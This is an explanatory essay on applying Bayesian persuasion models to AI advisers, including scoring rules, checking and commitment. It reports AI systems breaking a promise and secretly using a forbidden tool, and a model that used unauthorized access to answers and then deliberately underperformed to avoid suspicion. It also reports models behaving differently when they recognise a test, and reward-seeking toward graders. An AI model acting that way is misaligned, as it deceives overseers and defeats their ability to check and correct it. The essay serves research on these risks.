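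Dütting and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately best framing for a fixed rule is NP-hard. Choosing the framing and the rule together is more tractable. If the designer can induce any prior in a range without gaps, and the decision-maker accepts recommendations very slightly worse than her best action, a method exists whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than exponentially.

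One experiment applied the joint approach to an invented outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious buyers. The state is whether a product is chic or functional, and whether it is durable. The slogan and product description are the framing, and the disclosure rule determines which products the brand advertises and which of those it discounts. One language model writes a framing, a second estimates what buyers would believe after reading it, and a third scores its accuracy. A standard solver then finds the best disclosure rule for that belief, and the first model uses the result to revise its text. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved on their starting text, a real slogan and description that the clothing company Patagonia had written for a different audience.

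To check the estimated beliefs, Dütting and colleagues showed Patagonia's text to 55 people and asked which kinds of product a target customer would think more likely. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the group's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the four kinds of product in the same order. This supports using a model to predict how people read one particular text. The improvement comes from the solver, which assumes that buyers know the discount rule and apply Bayes' rule to it. Real shoppers would have to infer the discount rule from past sales. The experiment also did not test whether the new slogans and discounts would lead anyone to buy.

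## Does the model fit an AI whose reward we choose?

A prosecutor has his own goals, but an AI adviser's developers choose what to reward in training. In *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), a question on the web forum LessWrong, the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked whether the model could help people learn from an AI while limiting the risk that it manipulates them. Tadepalli was new to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He drew on the result that an expert reveals everything if its value function is convex and nothing if it is concave.

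Two people replied, both sceptically. One thought it would be hard to set up a real situation that fits the model, because an AI might get people to do something other than update by Bayes' rule. This commenter also doubted that a convex payoff would achieve much, since it might work only for simple, low-stakes questions or require a reward that already specified which beliefs people should have.

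The other commenter objected that nobody can list the possible states in advance for most real questions. This commenter also argued that, even with a list, the model addresses the wrong problem. Developers choose the AI's reward, so they can penalize it heavily for refusing to reveal the state. The harder task is getting it to reveal the state truthfully, and Bayesian persuasion assumes that the expert's messages are true.

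### Who lists the states?

A state doesn't have to describe the whole world. The commenter who raised the objection gave the example of predicting how much Apple's share price will rise next week. The list could cover only what matters to that prediction, such as how many iPhones Apple sold last quarter and how much time people spend on their Macs. The commenter still expected that such a list would be practically impossible to write in most cases.

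Kamenica and Gentzkow shorten the list another way, by defining the state as the result of the most informative investigation the expert could carry out. Every other investigation is then a blurred version of that one, and the expert only chooses how much to blur it.

For example, suppose the best forensic test comes back positive for 90% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. If the prosecutor can't find out anything more, the states are "positive" and "negative" instead of "guilty" and "innocent". Of every 100 defendants, 34 test positive, including 27 guilty ones, and 66 test negative, including 3 guilty ones. The prosecutor does best by reporting "guilty" for all the positives and a third of the negatives. Those 56 defendants include 28 guilty ones, so the judge convicts all 56. That is four fewer convictions than with a perfect test, and the method for finding the best rule is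 the same as before.

For an AI adviser, the state would be what the AI would report if it used everything it has access to and held nothing back. With this definition, we don't have to ask whether the AI knows the truth. But the decision-maker still needs a prior over the possible reports and has to know what each would mean for her choice. A patient who asks an AI whether a scan shows a fracture can meet both requirements, but not if the AI might report a disease she has never heard of.

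*Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti, 2015) studies an expert who considers more states possible than the decision-maker does. For example, a lawyer wants the largest possible refund for a client, and the judge wants to order a refund equal to the damage. Of every 100 such cases, 35 involve no damage, 40 involve $1,000, 15 involve $2,000 and 10 involve $3,000. The lawyer knows these frequencies, but the judge thinks that only $0 and $2,000 are possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

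If the judge sees evidence that rules out both of these amounts, she can't apply Bayes' rule, because it would require dividing by zero. Galperti assumes that she then replaces her theory with the lawyer's prior and updates that. But she keeps her theory as long as the evidence is compatible with it, and the lawyer can exploit this. The table shows his best investigation.

| Cases in each group, per 100 | What the judge believes | Refund |
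|---|---|---|
| 20 with no damage | $0 for certain | $0 |
| 15 with no damage, 15 with $2,000 | $0 or $2,000, equally likely | $2,000 |
| 30 with $1,000 | $2,000 for certain | $2,000 |
| 10 with $1,000, 10 with $3,000 | $1,000 or $3,000, equally likely | $3,000 |

The third group's message also occurs, very rarely, when the damage is $2,000, so a judge who thinks $1,000 is impossible concludes that the damage is $2,000. The average refund is about $1,800, although the average damage is $1,000. The lawyer would get $1,600 if he always hid the amounts she considers impossible, and $1,500 if he never did.

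In the standard model, a judge who is certain is always right, but here, in 30 cases out of 100, she is certain and almost always wrong. This happens even though nobody lies to her and every message follows a rule she knows. An AI that knows of many more possibilities than its user could mislead the user in the same way.

Galperti's judge has heard of a $1,000 damage and could describe it. A user may lack even a description of the relevant possibility, which takes her further from the standard model. The published version of this work, *Persuasion* (Galperti, 2019), gives conditions under which an expert does best by changing a decision-maker's worldview, and shows when the expert benefits from concealing evidence against that worldview.

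People can also be unaware of causes. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a decision-maker who doesn't know what else affects two variables may be wrong about which causes the other, and an expert can sometimes reverse her view. For example, she might believe poor sleep lowers her mood because she has overlooked a hormone that affects both. An adviser might persuade her that her mood is ruining her sleep. *Causal Persuasion* also describes "nitpicking", in which the expert corrects a real but unrelated mistake in a naive decision-maker's account, then uses that correction to introduce a false claim.

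All these models still assume that someone outside the game has listed every state. An AI's developers can't write a reward that depends on a possibility they haven't thought of. This objection is weakest for narrow questions whose possible answers are known, such as whether a contract contains a certain clause.

### Paying the AI for accurate beliefs

Even if we do have a list, penalizing silence is not enough, because an AI can avoid the penalty by saying "guilty" every time. A better reward depends on what the judge ends up believing and whether it is true. One such reward is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state. It is 0 if she was certain and right, about −0.69 if she gave the truth a probability of one half, and minus infinity if she was certain and wrong.

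With a prior of 0.3 and no disclosure, the expected score is

0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.61.

With full disclosure it is 0, the highest possible. In general, an AI with this reward has the value function

v̂(μ) = μ ln μ + (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ),

which is convex, so the AI reveals everything.

Other rewards are convex too. For example, the developers could reward the AI for the judge's confidence, meaning the probability she gives to whichever state she thinks more likely. This reward also leads to full disclosure if the AI's messages must be true. The last row of the table shows what happens if they can be false.

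| What the AI does | Average log score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | −0.61 | 0.70 |
| Follows the prosecutor's best rule | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Reveals everything | 0 | 1 |
| Always says "certainly innocent", and the judge believes it | −∞ | 1 |

An AI that knows the state and is rewarded for the judge's confidence has no reason to prefer the truth to a convincing lie. If it is unsure, it has a reason to lie. Suppose its evidence puts the probability of guilt at 0.8. An honest report leaves the judge with a confidence of 0.8, and a false claim of certainty raises this to 1. If the AI is instead rewarded by the log score, the honest report has the highest expected score, −0.50, compared with −0.93 for reporting 0.99.

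The log score therefore deals with both problems the second commenter separated, getting the AI to reveal the state and getting it to tell the truth. It also makes commitment unnecessary, because an AI that wants the judge to have accurate beliefs has no reason to break a rule of full disclosure.

Rewarding the log score can even outweigh an unwanted goal. Suppose an AI values each conviction at 1, as the prosecutor does, and its developers add the log score multiplied by a weight w. If a binding rule groups an innocent defendant with a guilty one, the AI gains one conviction. But the judge then assigns each defendant a 0.5 probability of guilt, instead of 0 for the innocent one and 1 for the guilty one, which lowers the AI's reward by 0.69w per defendant. The AI does best by disclosing everything when w is at least about 0.72.

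The weight w has to be twice as large if nothing binds the AI and the judge believes the probabilities it states. The AI can then report that the guilty defendant is certainly guilty and give the innocent one a 0.5 probability of guilt. It incurs the penalty of 0.69w only for the innocent defendant, so it gains by lying unless w is at least 1.44.

### Someone has to check the answer

To calculate the log score, the developers must find out whether the defendant was guilty. If they check only one case in 20, chosen at random after the AI has answered, the AI's expected score is a twentieth as large, but an honest report still earns the most. They can calculate the confidence reward without knowing whether the defendant was guilty, which makes it tempting where the truth is hard to establish.

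A biased check distorts the AI's reports. Suppose the person who checks the cases wrongly concludes that 20% of innocent defendants are guilty, and the AI can't tell which ones. For a defendant it knows to be innocent, the AI maximizes its expected score by reporting a 20% chance of guilt, because it is scored against the checker's conclusion. If the checker relies on the AI's report to decide who is guilty, a false report that persuades the checker can earn a perfect score.

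The first commenter's worry about simple, unimportant questions is partly justified here. Developers can score an AI on last week's weather forecasts or on cases with known diagnoses, but they can't wait 20 years to find out whether its advice on a pension reform was sound. Some important questions, though, are hard to answer but easy to check. A test can confirm a bug that took days to find, and a computer can verify a long proof.

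The same commenter's other worry, that the reward would have to specify which beliefs are good, is only partly right. Developers can write a reward based on the log score without knowing the answers, but they do have to decide which questions matter. Suppose an AI can tell a patient either which of two equally likely and harmless blood types she has or whether she has a dangerous allergy that affects 5% of patients, but not both. Telling her the blood type raises the AI's expected score by 0.69, while telling her whether she has the allergy raises it by only 0.20. To reverse this, the developers would have to give the allergy more weight, so they would need to know what matters to her.

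### Whether training installs the goal we reward

The calculations above treat the reward as the AI's goal. Training reinforces behaviour that earned a high reward, but an AI may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a video game, but which learned to run to the right instead.

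Højmark and colleagues study a more troubling possibility, which they call *reward-seeking*. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to aim for a high score whether or not the answer is what the developers wanted. This is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

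The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. In the other, the two preferences were the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool.
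4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise to get the task done.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, showed a similar pattern.

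The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn reward. This partly supports the commenter who said that developers can choose the reward, because the late version broke fewer promises than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But its honesty seems to have depended on that belief, since it broke most of its promises when the documents said that only its developers wanted honesty.

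A reward-seeking adviser would reveal everything where it expected an accurate check. Elsewhere, we can infer little about its value function from the log score. Højmark and colleagues point out that if there is no grader, the approval such a model pursues is undefined. If the grader is flawed, the model pursues what looks correct. It is hard to identify such a model in advance with tests, because a capable reward-seeker does well on them. Further training may only teach it more about what earns reward in each situation.

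The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader's influence with that of users, OpenAI's leaders and European law, and averaged the results over 14 programming tests. The models sided with the grader more often as training went on. The balance between the other three changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to any authority they read about.

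To test whether the method could identify what a model was following, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and leaders. The method identified the right party in most tests, although the model trained to please users often favoured the grader. They also applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

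These results don't measure how often any released product breaks promises. The o3 versions had no safety training, the documents were fictional, and the rise in reward-seeking was small or uncertain on some of the tests. The researchers also had to infer what the models were pursuing, and their method can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it only to avoid changes to some other goal. An economist would need to know which it is to write down the AI's utility function.

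### What could bind an AI to a rule

A trained model with fixed weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) resembles a disclosure rule because it gives each possible answer to an input with a set probability. Those probabilities stay the same unless someone changes the weights or the settings for drawing answers, so in this sense the rule binds the AI more tightly than a law binds a prosecutor.

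Fixed weights also make a random rule easier to check, because an auditor can give an AI the same case many times. About 200 runs on a case with a defendant known to be innocent would be enough to distinguish a rule that returns "guilty" three times in seven from one that returns it half the time.

The decision-maker in the model knows the rule, but nobody can read a modern AI's rule off its weights. She would have to learn it from experience or rely on an auditor, and both work only if the AI behaves the same way in cases that haven't been observed. The rule can depend on any detail of the input, including signs of a test, so an AI can follow one fixed rule that reveals everything to auditors and much less to users. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models that recognized a choice between the grader and the user as a test and changed their answer accordingly.

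Developers also replace models often, so a rule that an auditor has measured may not last long. Even while the weights are fixed, the rule may not be the one an expert with commitment would choose. That depends on how people responded to the AI's messages during training. If they adjusted their trust as the AI's habits changed, training would favour rules that stay credible, like the prosecutor's. If they took each message at face value, training would favour whichever message got the best response in each case, true or not.

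A company could instead publish rules for how its AI should behave. Users would then know what the company intends, as employers know a school's grading policy. But the model also has to follow the rules, and it can know a rule and still break it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version of o3 recalled from the fictional documents that OpenAI's leaders regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail unless it edited the file. It promised the supervisor never to use the editing tool, then used it without telling anyone.

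An outside institution could strengthen commitment by acting as the AI equivalent of a trial registry. It could hold a copy of the weights, confirm that the company is running the same model, and test it on cases that look like ordinary use. The rule would have to be specific enough for a tester to recognize a violation, so "say which side effects the trial found" would work better than "be helpful".

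### An AI that can act for itself

The expert in the model can influence events only through information. But many AI systems now work as agents that edit files, send messages and spend money, so they don't always have to persuade anyone. In the promise-breaking test, the supervisor's beliefs mattered little once the AI had access to the tool.

The earlier garage example would change in the same way. As an adviser, the AI could get each repair ordered at most 60% of the time. If it can place the orders itself, it can order every repair, and her beliefs no longer limit it. She then has to rely on permissions, spending caps and the ability to cancel.

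An agent can also act to control what people learn. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like the prosecutor, it shaped the evidence others would see, but it had announced no rule, and the people reading the result did not know it had seen the answers.

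The first commenter's concern about Bayesian updating also applies here. The models of biased decision-makers in an earlier section fix the bias in advance and let the expert respond to it. But an AI that talks to someone every day might change how she weighs evidence, for example by teaching her to distrust other sources, and a theory with a fixed updating rule can't represent that change.

### Where the model still helps

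None of these objections affects the result that an expert does at least as well with commitment as with any other form of communication. Developers can use this limit as a test even if they know nothing about an AI's disclosure rule. Suppose a treatment is right for 30% of patients, and a patient should accept it only if it is at least 50% likely to be right for her. If patients start with the correct prior and update correctly, information alone can get at most 60% of them to accept. If 75% accept on an AI's advice, the model can't fully explain why. The patients may trust the AI too much or have started with the wrong prior, or the AI may be influencing them in some other way.

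The model is also a useful pessimistic case for an adviser that can't lie. A safeguard that only stops an AI from making false statements could leave users no better off than the judge, who gained nothing from the prosecutor's true messages. An AI that lies to a trusting user can do more damage than this.

The assumptions are easier to meet if people take the expert's role and an AI is the decision-maker. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as one way to get useful behaviour from AI systems whose goals differ from ours. *Incentive compatibility* means arranging a situation so that each party does what the designer wants by pursuing its own interests. The paper's simplest example is two greedy agents sharing a cake. If the agent who cuts the cake chooses second, it will cut evenly.

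Rules like this change what an agent gets for its actions, while Bayesian persuasion changes only what it knows. Suppose a company's AI agent handles payments and pauses one for human review only if it thinks fraud is more likely than not. Of every 100 payments, 30 have a 70% risk of fraud, 30 have a 40% risk and the rest have none. The company wants a person to review every payment with a risk of 40% or more. If the company's screening tool shows the agent the exact risk, the agent pauses only the 30 payments with a 70% risk. If the tool instead labels both risky groups "elevated", the agent can't tell them apart and pauses all 60, because their average risk is 55%.

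The company can commit to this rule because it controls the screening software. It can make the messages truthful, and it writes the list of states. It doesn't need to retrain the agent, so the approach may suit a company that bought its AI from someone else. In an early experiment in this direction, Bai and colleagues had a small model choose hints for a larger one, although the two models had the same goal.

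The model's weakest assumption is about the agent's goal, because the company has to know that the agent's threshold is 50%. If the threshold were 60%, the agent would pause none of the payments labelled "elevated", and the company would lose even the 30 reviews it gets by showing the exact risk. The agent must also have no other way to find out the risk. An agent that can search the company's files might look up the original scores and would then pause only 30 payments.
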